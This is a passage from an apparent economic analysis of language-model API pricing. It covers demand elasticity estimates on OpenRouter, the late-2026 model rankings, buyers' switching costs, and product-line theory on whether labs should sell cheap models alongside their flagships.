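Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise on OpenRouter reduced sales by 1.11%, while Aubakirova and colleagues' figures imply a drop of 0.05% to 0.07%. The estimates differ because the two teams compared different things.

Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open-weight model, using an equation of this form:

log *Q* = −*e* log *P* + *a* + *b* + other terms.

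Here *Q* is the number of tokens a host processes for one model on one day, and *P* is the price it charges. The term *a* covers everything that affects all hosts of the model that day, such as a burst of publicity. The term *b* covers the lasting strengths and weaknesses of the host's service for that model. The other terms cover the service's speed, its delay and the longest prompt it accepts. The estimate of *e* from 32,539 observations was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so a host that raised its price by 10% would lose about 10% of its tokens. This estimate measures only how much business moves between sellers of the same model in the short run.

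Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, plotted each model's total use against the average price its users paid. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Cheap models get hardly any more use than expensive ones because the expensive ones are usually better.

Suppose a strong model costs $2 and a weak one $0.20, and each processes a trillion tokens. On a plot of usage against price, the line between them is flat, so the elasticity appears to be zero. Yet every customer of the strong model might leave if its price rose to $2.20. A flat line across models of different quality therefore can't establish Aubakirova and colleagues' conclusion that closed labs have pricing power in important work, though that conclusion may well be true. In Demirer and colleagues' regressions, leaving out controls for differences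 between models halved the estimated elasticity to 0.55.

The formula that links margin to elasticity can be used to check both figures. At an elasticity of 0.07, a seller could keep increasing its profit by raising its price, without limit, so no seller can be in that position. At 1.11, the most profitable price would leave a host with 90 cents of each dollar of revenue after marginal cost. But CoreWeave's September price for gpt-oss-120b left little room for profit, so hosts seem to expect to lose much more business in the months after a price increase than the study found over days.

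The short-run figure could be low because few buyers compare prices every day. A shortage of chips would also lower it, since a host at full capacity can't take on more requests however little it charges. OpenRouter favours cheaper hosts by default, which raises the estimate without any decision by a buyer.

Neither study measures how many customers OpenAI would lose if it alone raised Luna's price. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price on 30 July 2026. In early August, Luna's weekly tokens on OpenRouter were up 738%, according to 华尔街见闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. An 8.4-fold rise in use after the price fell to a fifth implies an elasticity of about 1.3 (log 8.4 / log 5). The effect of the price alone may have been smaller, because Luna was only five weeks old and probably gaining users anyway. It may have been larger over a longer period, as slower buyers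 finished their tests.

The end of a free offer also provides some evidence of price sensitivity. Weekly use of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash on OpenRouter fell by more than half, from 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week to 6.2 trillion in the week after, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*.

### $24.8 billion in forgone savings

Nagle and Yue estimated what buyers lost by staying with closed models. For each closed model and each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper and also scored higher on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 0.75 to 0.67 on graduate-level science questions and by 0.52 to 0.46 on programming. It cost $0.18 per million input tokens, against $2.00, and yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. Where such an alternative existed, Nagle and Yue moved all of the closed model's use to it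 and added up

savings = Σ *q*(*p* − *p*′),

where *q* is the number of tokens, *p* the closed model's price and *p*′ the alternative's. Depending on the benchmark and on which alternative they picked, buyers would have saved 57% to 80% of everything they spent on OpenRouter, with a median of 71%. Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for API use in 2025, which gives $24.8 billion.

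This is a large extrapolation, since OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of that market. Nagle and Yue argue that relying on OpenRouter data makes their estimate conservative, because people who choose a marketplace are more open to alternatives than other buyers. But the calculation also assumes that models with equal benchmark scores do the same work equally well, and that a lower price per token makes the whole task cheaper. It also holds prices fixed, although closed labs would surely have cut theirs if most of their customers had started to leave. Nagle and Yue present the sum as the value buyers place on things that benchmarks and prices don't show, which is a better description than waste.

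The puzzle was also mainly about larger models. In one week of September 2025, the leading makers' models took in roughly $4.3 million on OpenRouter. Anthropic earned $2.7 million of that, and its most popular models there were mid-tier Sonnets. The discount was much smaller at the bottom of the market. Nagle and Yue also did the calculation in reverse and found that moving users of open-weight models to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well would have raised spending by only 1% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue. Many open-weight models had a cheaper closed rival, such as one of Google's Flash-Lite models. Buyers could therefore have saved some of the $24.8 billion by moving to a newer closed model.

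### OpenRouter in December 2026

A year later the ranking had changed completely. The table lists the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week ending 7 December 2026, with their totals for the last thirty days.

| Model | Maker | Week, trillions of tokens | Thirty days, trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, October version | DeepSeek, China | 77.8 | 326 |
| V4.1 Flash, September version | DeepSeek, China | 13.0 | 61.7 |
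| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai, China | 12.6 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | 9.8 | 32.2 |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent, China | 8.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, US | 7.4 | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 5.0 | 18.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax, China | 4.6 | 18.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, free | Nvidia, US | 4.6 | 17.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | 3.7 | 16.3 |

In the week to 22 November, six of the top nine models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Those six processed 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. A year earlier, one of the top nine was Chinese, and the whole marketplace processed 7 trillion tokens a week.

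News reports often compare the Chinese total with an American one, which was 19 trillion that week. This comparison makes the American labs look weaker than they are because it leaves out every model below ninth place. DoNews found that among the top twenty models in the week to 1 November, Chinese models accounted for 75% of tokens and American models for 25%.

Open-weight models had also gained. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts them at 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, they processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The gateway's average price per token fell 23% that month. These figures cover particular services, not the whole market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model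 economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open model use "incredibly imprecise".

Revenue is harder to observe, but list prices give some idea. Over the thirty days, the two versions of V4.1 Flash processed 12 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5. Opus output costs 33 times as much as V4.1 Flash output off-peak and 17 times as much at peak. If the two models' users had a similar mix of input and output, Opus earned more on OpenRouter than V4.1 Flash did. Yicai Global likewise reports that Chinese makers have trouble turning their lead in traffic into revenue.

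The ranking of the American labs' cheap models is consistent with price mattering a lot to buyers, but not being the only factor. Google's Flash-Lite, at three to five times Luna's list price, isn't in the daily, weekly or monthly top ten. Haiku 5.5 has the same list price as Luna for short prompts, but it processed less than half as many tokens on the latest day.

### The rise of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

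V4.1 Flash overtook its rivals although its list prices for fresh input and output were higher than Luna's, even off-peak. Its predecessor, V4 Flash, led OpenRouter at the start of August with 13% of all tokens. V4.1 Flash had 24% of the total in the week of 5 to 11 October. It processed 41 trillion tokens that week, 60% more than the week before (Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*).

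DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October. The new version processed 33.6 trillion tokens in its first full week, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, and more than twice that in early December. DoNews gives several reasons for the growth. Developers didn't have to change their code, because DeepSeek kept the same address for the new version. The model had also improved at programming and using tools, which matters for agents that read, act and check in a loop. These agents also benefit from V4.1 Flash's low price for cached input.

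For these buyers, the cheapest adequate model was the one that finished an agent's job at the lowest cost, which is hard to work out from a price list. In the earlier example of a mostly cached request, V4.1 Flash was 29% cheaper than Luna off-peak and no cheaper at peak. That difference is too small to explain 12 times the traffic by itself, unless the buyers regard the two models as nearly interchangeable and watch their costs very closely. A simpler explanation is that many of them found V4.1 Flash better for agents.

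Other cheap models have lost traffic as quickly as they gained it, which suggests that customers had little trouble switching. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was first on OpenRouter in the week to 26 July with 10.5 trillion tokens, but its weekly volume had halved by early August. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its volume in the week to 7 December.

### Start-ups and large companies

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and they are younger and closer to the start-up world than business customers in general. Nearly half of their tokens in 2025 went to programming and about 15% to role-play. They have also chosen a service designed to make switching models easy. Large companies are more likely to buy directly from a lab or through their cloud provider. OpenRouter's figures exclude that traffic, as well as the use of models that companies run on their own machines.

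A single program can process more tokens with a model than a whole marketplace does. 华尔街见闻 reported that the open-source coding tool OpenCode processed 8 trillion tokens with V4 Flash on 1 August. That was more than the marketplace OpenRouter processed with the model all week. OpenCode's users paid for 3 trillion of their tokens, and the other 5 trillion were free trials.

There is some evidence that larger companies are switching to cheaper models too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described companies shifting from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones in July. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese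 open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

The examples show that well-known companies use these models, but not how much of their work they use them for. The chairs regard the trend as a security risk, so they had reason to emphasise it. They also warned that removing the models later would take years. If so, a company that has built its products around one model's weights can't switch nearly as easily as a developer who picks a model on OpenRouter.

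### What keeps buyers from switching

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons buyers stay with a closed model, but they can't tell from their data which matter most. Some of the usual reasons keep buyers on a lab's cheap models, while others mainly keep them on its larger ones.

Changing the model's name in a request takes minutes, but finding out whether the new model does the job takes longer. Suppose a company sends GPT-6 Luna 10 billion tokens a month and gets 1 billion back, which costs $1,500 without caching. A rival that was 30% cheaper would save it $450 a month. If testing the rival took $8,000 of engineers' time, the savings would take about 18 months to cover it, and by then both models would probably be out of date.

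In late June 2026 the same traffic cost $16,000 a month on Luna and $1,680 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash, so the savings from switching would have covered the cost of the test in under three weeks. Testing costs therefore deter buyers from leaving a cheap model only while its price is close to its rivals', and they deter buyers more as the whole tier gets cheaper. Bills for larger models are usually big enough to justify a test, but the test is also harder, because judging a day's programming takes far more effort than checking whether a model has labelled an email correctly.

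A model that answers customers has to work reliably, but failure rates among hosts of gpt-oss-120b ranged from zero to almost a third of requests. That is a good reason to avoid the cheapest host, but not to pay for a closed model when another host serves the same weights reliably. In the cheap tier, the need for reliability therefore helps competent hosts more than labs. Reliability matters more for larger models, where one mistake can ruin hours of work. As Aubakirova and colleagues point out, code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than a few dollars of API calls. An established lab also gives customers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, which a small host may not.

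**Data rules.** Privacy law or a client's contract may bar a company from sending personal records to an unfamiliar supplier, or to one in China. This affects cheap models at least as much as large ones, since they often sort customers' emails and forms. But these rules do little to protect closed models from open ones, because a company can run open weights in its own data centre or rent them from an approved host. Nagle and Yue met some organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, and others that feared foreign agents could intercept their requests even when the model ran locally. These misconceptions protect every closed model, though presumably only until somebody corrects them.

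Running a Chinese model on an American host keeps the data out of China, but it doesn't rule out hidden faults in the weights. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would help the American labs' cheap tiers most, because Chinese models are their strongest rivals on price. It wouldn't restore the labs' old prices, since the chairs also want the United States to build up its own open-weight models, and buyers can already choose gpt-oss-120b, Gemma or Nemotron. Amazon's Ergo processed 2.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first week.

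A company that already has a contract with Microsoft, Amazon or Google can add a model from the same cloud without approving a new supplier, and it may have promised to spend a certain amount there anyway. This keeps business away from DeepSeek's own API and from small hosts. It protects the labs less, because the clouds sell open-weight models too. Azure offered models from Meta and DeepSeek alongside OpenAI's during the period Demirer and colleagues studied. The labs probably benefit most on their larger models, since a buyer who wants Claude can get it from several clouds at the same price, while a buyer who needs only a cheap model can pick any adequate one from its cloud's list.

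Habit can keep buyers from switching. Nagle and Yue suggest that managers now see OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as safe choices, as in the old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. Habit can also keep buyers on a cheap model for a while, because few look closely at a small bill. But Aubakirova and colleagues found that users were most likely to stay with a model if they had adopted it when it could do something new. About 40% of the users who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick kept few users, whichever month they started. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was an exception among cheap models because it kept users who started in July 2024, its launch month, but those who started later soon left.

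## When does it pay a lab to sell a cheap model beside a flagship?

A lab with the only good cheap model may earn more by not selling it, because customers who could buy it instead would pay less for the flagship. Once a rival sells an equally good cheap model at cost, the lab gains nothing by withholding its own, but it would also make little profit by selling it. Whether the cheap model is still worth selling depends on why buyers might prefer the lab's version, how scarce chips are and what else the lab sells.

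### Identical products and different ones

In Bertrand's argument, two sellers of the same product undercut each other down to marginal cost. When sellers' costs differ, though, competition brings the price down only to the second-cheapest seller's cost. If one host can serve a model for $0.10 per million tokens and its nearest rival for $0.20, the first can win every customer at $0.19 and keep almost half of the price. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) found the same pattern with a platform that learns which providers answer well enough and sends each request to the cheapest of them. On such a platform, buyers could pay less than under today's fixed prices when qualified providers had similar costs, and more when one had a large cost advantage. An unusually efficient lab could therefore profit from a cheap model even if buyers saw no difference between it and its rivals.

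A seller can also escape Bertrand's result by offering a different quality. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, analysed two firms that choose their quality first and their price afterwards. Production costs nothing, and richer consumers will pay more for quality. If incomes are spread evenly from *a* to *b*, with *b* between 2*a* and 4*a*, and the two qualities are fairly close, the firms earn

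cheaper product: ((*b* − 2*a*) / 3)² × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) / *u*₁

better product: ((2*b* − *a*) / 3)² × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) / *u*₂

where *u*₁ is the quality of the cheaper product and *u*₂ that of the better one. Both expressions contain the quality gap, *u*₂ − *u*₁, so both firms' revenue goes to zero as the gap closes. The table gives some values for incomes between 1 and 3, where buying nothing counts as a quality of 1.

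| Quality of cheaper product | Quality of better product | Revenue of cheaper | Revenue of better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.11 | 1.39 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Raising the better product's quality from 3 to 4 doubles the cheaper firm's revenue, because the two firms compete less for the same buyers. Raising the cheaper product's quality from 2 to 2.5 halves the better firm's revenue and also hurts the cheaper firm. For AI, this predicts that flagship prices will come under pressure when cheap models catch up and recover when a new flagship pulls ahead.

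Shaked and Sutton also found that only two firms can make money. If a third enters, competition among the best products makes them so cheap that nobody wants a worse one at any price. That result is unlikely to hold for language models, because it assumes that the best product costs nothing to make. A flagship's price can't stay below the cost of running it, so a company with a million emails to tag will still want a small model even if labs compete hard on flagships.

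### One lab with two models

In Shaked and Sutton's model, each firm sells one product. Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) studies a single seller with a product line. The seller knows how tastes vary across the market but can't tell one buyer from another. A lab is in much the same position. It can't see what a request is worth to the customer, so it posts a menu of models and prices and lets customers choose. The danger is that the cheap model will cannibalise sales of the expensive one.

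Suppose a lab has two hundred potential customers, each with one unit of work to do.

| | Flagship | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each of 100 demanding buyers | 10 | 4 |
| Value to each of 100 other buyers | 3 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 3 | 0.2 |

If the lab sells only the flagship, it charges 10 and earns 7 from each demanding buyer, or 700 in total. If it adds the cheap model at a price of 2, it also earns 1.8 from each of the other buyers, or 180 in total. But a demanding buyer could then gain 2 by buying the cheap model, which is worth 4 to them, so the lab has to cut the flagship's price to 8 to keep them. It loses 200 from the price cut and earns 680 from both models, so it does better to sell only the flagship.

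In this example, the lab's whole loss comes from lowering the flagship's price to keep demanding buyers from trading down. None of them do, so a lab that counted only the customers who moved from its flagship to its cheap model would conclude that there was no cannibalisation.

The decision also depends on the number of undemanding buyers. Each brings in 1.8, so 112 of them would make up for the 200 lost on the flagship. A lab without close rivals should therefore sell a cheap model when there is a great deal of easy work, and be reluctant when most of its income comes from demanding customers.

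### Weakening the cheap version

The lab's third option is to sell a worse cheap model than it could. In Mussa and Rosen's analysis, the seller gives customers who value quality less a lower quality than would be efficient, because that makes the cheap product less tempting to everyone else. Suppose the lab shortens the longest prompt its cheap model accepts. Demanding buyers, who often send long documents, now value the model at 2.5 instead of 4, while the others value it at 1.8 instead of 2. The lab can charge 1.8 for the cheap model and 9.3 for the flagship, earning 160 + 630 = 790, which is more than the 680 or 700 it would earn from the other two options.

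*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) showed that this practice can leave everybody better off. In the example, the demanding buyers pay 9.3 instead of 10, the others lose nothing, and the lab earns 90 more than it would without the cheap model. A well-known case is Intel's 486SX processor of 1991, a 486DX with the math unit disabled, which Intel sold for $258 when the full chip cost $588.

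Weakening a product pays only if it mainly puts off buyers who would pay more for the full version. If the lab made its cheap model half as useful to everyone, worth 2 to demanding buyers and 1 to the rest, it would charge 1 for that model and 9 for the flagship, and earn 680 again. A related result in *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) is that a weakened version doesn't pay if it is worth the same fraction of the full product's value to every buyer. *When is Price Discrimination Profitable?* (Anderson and Dana, 2005) gives a more general test for a seller that can choose any quality within a range. Selling several qualities pays if the net value that extra quality creates, as a share of the product's whole net value, is larger for buyers willing to pay more.

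Unlike the 486SX, small language models really do cost less to run. In the example, the flagship costs 15 times as much per unit, and serving it to undemanding buyers would cost at least as much as it is worth to them. A lab therefore has a legitimate reason to sell a less capable model. Limits that save no computing, such as a missing feature the model could easily support, would suggest deliberate weakening. Anthropic's surcharge on long Haiku 5.5 prompts is a borderline case, since it probably discourages demanding customers from using Haiku but also reflects a real cost. If the surcharge is meant to protect the larger models, competition from GPT-6 Luna should make it hard to keep.

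Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, extend Mussa and Rosen's approach to buyers with many different tasks. This seems hopelessly complicated for the seller, since every buyer has a different list of tasks and values. But under their assumptions a single number describes each buyer:

θ = (∫ *w*ᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) d*i*)^(1−σ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the value of task *i*, and σ, between 0 and 1, describes how well extra tokens keep improving the result. With σ at 0.5, a law firm that values 4% of its possible tasks at 10 and the rest at 0 has a θ of 2, and so does a retailer that values every task at 2. The two buyers would choose the same item from the menu, although their work looks very different.

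The most profitable menu again gives most buyers less than the efficient quality. The seller can offer this menu by charging a fee for access to a budget, which the buyer then spends on tokens priced at cost. If labs had this much control over their customers, they would profit from access fees and sell tokens cheaply. Subscriptions work a little like this, but API pricing mostly doesn't.

### When a rival has the same cheap model

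Now suppose a rival sells an equally good cheap model at cost, which is 0.2. A demanding buyer can get a model worth 4 for 0.2, a gain of 3.8, so the lab can charge at most 6.2 for its flagship. It earns 3.2 from each demanding buyer, or 320 in total, and the other buyers pay 0.2 for a cheap model. If the lab sells a cheap model too, it has to match the price of 0.2 and earns nothing on it. The table adds two cases in which the lab's cheap model has some advantage.

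| | Flagship only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 700 | 680 |
| Rival sells an equal cheap model at cost | 320 | 320 |
| As above, but the lab's cheap model costs only 0.1 to run | 320 | 330 |
| As above, but costs are equal and buyers value the lab's cheap model at 0.3 more | 320 | 350 |

Withholding the cheap model no longer protects the flagship, because the rival's model has already pulled the flagship's price down. A lab that had held back a good cheap model, or priced it high to protect the flagship, should therefore stop doing so soon after a close rival appears. We would then see a sudden, large price cut on the cheap tier and a much smaller change on higher tiers.

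The cheap tier then earns only the premium buyers will pay for the lab's version over the rival's. They might pay a little more for reliability or for having one contract. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds another reason, which is what a customer learns while building on a particular model. Two models with the same benchmark scores can need different instructions and checks, so switching takes work. If this is an important source of profit, long-standing customers should be paying more than new ones would accept, and labs should be competing hardest for businesses that haven't yet built on a model.

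### Fighting brands and pruned lines

Companies in other industries have responded to cheap rivals in opposite ways. When Hewlett-Packard entered IBM's market with a cheaper laser printer, IBM brought out the LaserPrinter E, its existing printer with software that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. When competition in home computers increased in 1996, DEC stopped selling them and kept its more expensive desktops and servers. Johnson and Myatt (2002), in *Multiproduct Quality Competition*, set out to explain both choices. They call a cheap product launched against a rival a "fighting brand" and use "pruning" to mean dropping products from the bottom of the range.

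In their analysis, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Suppose 40 of every 100 buyers value a unit of quality at 10 and the other 60 value it at 3. The cheap product has one unit of quality, the flagship has two, and neither costs anything to make. A lone seller earns the most, 800, by selling 40 flagships at 20 each. Then a rival that can make only the cheap product brings 50 cheap units to market. The cheap product's price settles at 3, which limits the flagship's price to 13. The first firm now earns 520 if it sells only flagships. If it also sells ten cheap units to the buyers the rival hasn't reached, it earns 550.

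The fighting brand is profitable here because the rival can't or won't serve everyone. In the Bertrand example, the rival could serve everyone, so the price fell to cost and a second cheap model earned nothing. Which result applies to AI labs depends largely on whether competing hosts have spare chips.

Johnson and Myatt found that fighting brands need a distinct group of low-value buyers the incumbent had been ignoring. If buyers' valuations are spread smoothly, so that each additional unit sold brings in less revenue than the one before, the incumbent responds to entry by selling less at the low end, and may leave it altogether. API customers seem to form distinct groups, with programmers buying near the frontier and bulk users well below it, which favours fighting brands.

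Three more of their predictions are easy to check against what the labs do:

- Fighting brands appear mainly when the entrant can't match the incumbent's best product.
- A fighting brand is at least as good as the entrant's weakest product.
- Where demand is smooth, an entrant that improves makes the incumbent more likely to leave the low end.

British Airways did both. It cut economy seats on long-haul flights to concentrate on business travellers, and it launched the no-frills airline Go in Europe after easyJet had opened up that market. Johnson and Myatt offer their theory as one explanation for these cases but didn't test it statistically.

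Bergemann and colleagues analyse a closed leader that sells a single, better model against open-source sellers that charge marginal cost. Buyers fall into three groups according to the value of their work, θ. Those with the lowest θ use only open models. Those with the highest use only the leader's model and get the same quality as they would without competition. Those in between also use only the leader's model, but the leader must give them enough quality to keep them from adding open-source tokens. The analysis therefore predicts that buyers will choose a supplier by the value of their work and not mix suppliers. Most firms on Azure did nearly all their work with one model, which fits this prediction, though Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models.

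Bergemann and colleagues also use a numerical example to compare this market with one in which a single firm owns both models. In the example, the better model reaches more buyers when competitors supply the cheap one, because a firm that owns both earns a margin on the cheap model and so has less reason to move customers to the better one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have models in all three tiers, though labs might be expected to stay out of each other's tiers if they could choose freely. Johnson and Myatt describe a 1989 analysis by Champsaur and Rochet in which two firms choose product lines that don't overlap because this softens price competition.

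Fabra and Montero (2022) offer a possible reason. If buyers have to spend effort finding out what each seller offers, many will buy from a seller they already know. Each seller then wants a full range for its own customers, even if that means competing head-to-head. This describes a company with an OpenAI contract fairly well but doesn't fit an OpenRouter customer nearly as well. If this explanation is right, the labs' cheap models should do better in direct sales than on marketplaces. However, overlapping ranges don't prove the explanation, because Johnson and Myatt (2018), in *Determinants of product lines*, found that anything from complete overlap to complete separation can occur even when firms don't try to soften competition.

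### Lower prices without lost customers

In the two-hundred-buyer example, all hundred demanding buyers stay with the lab's flagship, but the lab's profit falls from 700 to 320 because the rival gives those buyers a good alternative. Economists call a market contestable when rivals can enter it easily and leave without losing their investment. The established firm in such a market has to keep its prices low even if no rival ever enters.

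Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, applies the idea to open-weight models. He argues that a huge number of customers would leave if the frontier labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, and that the labs set their prices accordingly. He compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which lower the price of the original and push its maker to develop something better. He also notes the argument's main weakness, which is that the theory assumes almost no unrecoverable costs, while training a frontier model involves very large ones.

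The objection is weaker for models that already exist. A host can download the weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rent chips by the hour, and stop if the business loses money. The theory therefore fits the hosting of small open-weight models well but fits competition between new flagships poorly. Such easy entry and exit should hold down prices mainly for work that a released model can already do.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same case about China, citing industry reports that DeepSeek has "anchored" API prices there since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. If so, open-weight models' market share is a poor measure of their influence. A better test is whether closed labs cut prices soon after a strong open-weight release, including on models that kept their customers.

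Prices in early 2025 suggest that such an anchor can be weak. Du records that DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before answering, launched at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power more than cost, which is plausible, although DeepSeek may have had a cheaper design. But R1 did not bring the price of the leading models close to its own. Reasoning models in Du's data for the next quarter still cost $10, or 23 times as much as other models.

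Alderson mainly worries that the open-weight alternative will disappear. He points to stricter licences, such as Moonshot's requirement that very large users of Kimi K2.6 display its name, and to Meta's decision to keep its Muse Spark models closed, though Meta has since released an open version. If he is right about the mechanism, prices should rise, or at least stop falling, when makers of open-weight models keep their newest models closed.

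### Profit per chip-hour

The two-hundred-buyer example also assumes that the lab can serve everyone who is willing to pay. Labs often can't, and then every chip that runs the cheap model is one that can't run the flagship. The lab should compare

profit per chip-hour = (price − cost) / chip-hours per unit

across its models. Suppose the costs in the example are all chip rental, at 0.2 an hour. The cheap model then needs one chip-hour per unit and the flagship needs 15. With the rival selling at cost, the flagship earns 3.2 / 15 = 0.21 per chip-hour and the cheap model earns nothing, so a lab that is short of chips should give them all to the flagship.

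If the rival is also short of chips, it can't serve the whole market at cost, and the price of cheap models rises to some level *p*. The lab can then sell the flagship for *p* + 6, because the alternative also costs more. Per chip-hour, the lab earns *p* − 0.2 on the cheap model and (*p* + 3) / 15 on the flagship. These earnings are equal when *p* is about 0.43. A shortage that slightly more than doubles the price of cheap models would therefore make them the better use of a chip, even though the flagship earns far more on each sale.

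Real list prices allow a rough version of this test. Chip rental costs the same per hour whichever model is running, so ranking models by revenue per chip-hour also ranks them by profit. A million output tokens cost 40 times as much on Claude Opus 5.5 as on Haiku 5.5, so on output alone, Haiku matches Opus's revenue per chip-hour only if a chip can generate 40 times as many tokens with it. That would be likely if Opus had 40 times as many active parameters, but outsiders don't know the models' sizes and so can't tell which is the better use of Anthropic's chips.

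Labs that think this way should ration whichever tier earns less per chip-hour or raise its price, and sell it cheaply when chips would otherwise stand idle. DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices fit this prediction. OpenAI's July cut to Luna's price is harder to explain, because the company's computing capacity wasn't keeping up with demand. Perhaps Luna uses so few chips that the extra traffic hardly matters, or perhaps OpenAI valued Luna's customers for something other than their API payments.

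### Paying for the training

A lab that sells a model at marginal cost earns nothing to pay for training it. Bertrand competition is therefore hard to sustain in the long run, since no lab would knowingly train a model just to sell it at cost. But once the model exists, the training money is already spent, and selling at any price above the running cost is better than not selling. So a price war is weak evidence about whether a cheap tier is worth having, and whether the lab trains a successor is better evidence.

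A small model can be cheap to train. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 3.2 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, which costs around $210,000 on H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their maximum speed. Data, staff and failed attempts add to that, and a lab's cheap model may be much larger. Suppose the total is $20 million and the lab earns 5 cents per million tokens after running costs. To break even, it has to sell 400 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. Luna processed 33 trillion in thirty days on OpenRouter alone, so a large lab could sell that many, but a newcomer would struggle.

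Distillation lowers the cost of developing a cheap model for a lab that already has a flagship. If it cut the $20 million to $5 million, the lab would need to sell only 100 trillion tokens. We should therefore expect new cheap models to tend to follow new flagships, and labs with a flagship to keep selling cheap models at margins that drive out companies without one. The advantage is smaller than it would have been a few years ago, because a newcomer can now start from somebody else's open weights.

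Du found that, across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price. This is more likely because expensive training produces better models, for which buyers will pay more, than because labs pass on part of their training costs.

### Giving the cheap model away

A lab can also sell its cheap model at cost, or give it away, to increase sales of something else. Economists call two products complements when having one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. A free model might bring in customers who later buy the flagship, a subscription or cloud computing. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* predicts that as tokens get cheaper, profits will move towards complements such as stored memory and the connections between a model and a customer's other software.

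In the two-hundred-buyer example, suppose the lab gives the cheap model to the hundred undemanding buyers while its rival still charges 0.2. Running it costs the lab 20. Demanding buyers can use the free model too, so the flagship's highest possible price falls from 6.2 to 6.0, which costs the lab another 20. Each new flagship customer brings in 3.0, so the lab needs 14 more of them to come out ahead, or about one for every seven free users. That is a high target, so a free tier probably needs limits that make it unattractive for serious work.

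Releasing the weights goes further, because it lets other companies sell the model too. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, treats this as a choice between licensing income now and faster improvement later with outsiders' help. Habibi found that language-model researchers did significantly more research after Meta released its first LLaMA model. A company with many products can use the resulting improvements in all of them.

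The theory predicts that companies owning a moderate share of the uses of language models will be the most likely to release their models openly. A small firm has few products that outsiders' work could improve, and it needs the licence fees. A firm that owned nearly every use would gain little from outsiders' work compared with its own research. Even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the possible uses, so they fall in the middle. In Habibi's data, they were 20% more likely than other for-profit companies to release a model openly.

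For every 10 points by which a model beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark, its maker was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. Labs should therefore open their small models first, where their lead is smallest, and keep their flagships closed. Google already does this with Gemma and Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have fewer other products to improve, should be slower to release weights and quicker to use a low-priced closed model to attract customers to the rest of their range.

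## What are cheap models worth when they work under a larger model?

In the two-hundred-buyer example, each job went to one model, so any job given to the cheap model was lost to the flagship. Buyers can also use both on the same job. Anthropic suggests having Fable or Opus plan the work and hand subtasks to Haiku 5.5. If a cheap model makes the flagship more useful, a lab might gain by selling the cheap model even at cost. That depends on how much the combination saves and whether both models have to come from the same lab.

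Models can work together in three ways. In a cascade, the small model answers every request first, and the large one takes over when the answer looks wrong. In routing, a program called a router reads each request and sends it to one model. In delegation, a large model plans the job and hands parts of it to subagents, often smaller models, which return their results.

### Trying the small model first

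A cascade always pays for the small model's attempt and for a check of its answer. It pays for the large model only when the answer fails the check. Let *s* be the cost of the attempt, *k* the cost of the check, *L* the cost of the large model and *a* the share of answers that pass. The average request costs *s* + *k* + (1 − *a*)*L*, which is less than *L* when

*s* + *k* < *aL*.

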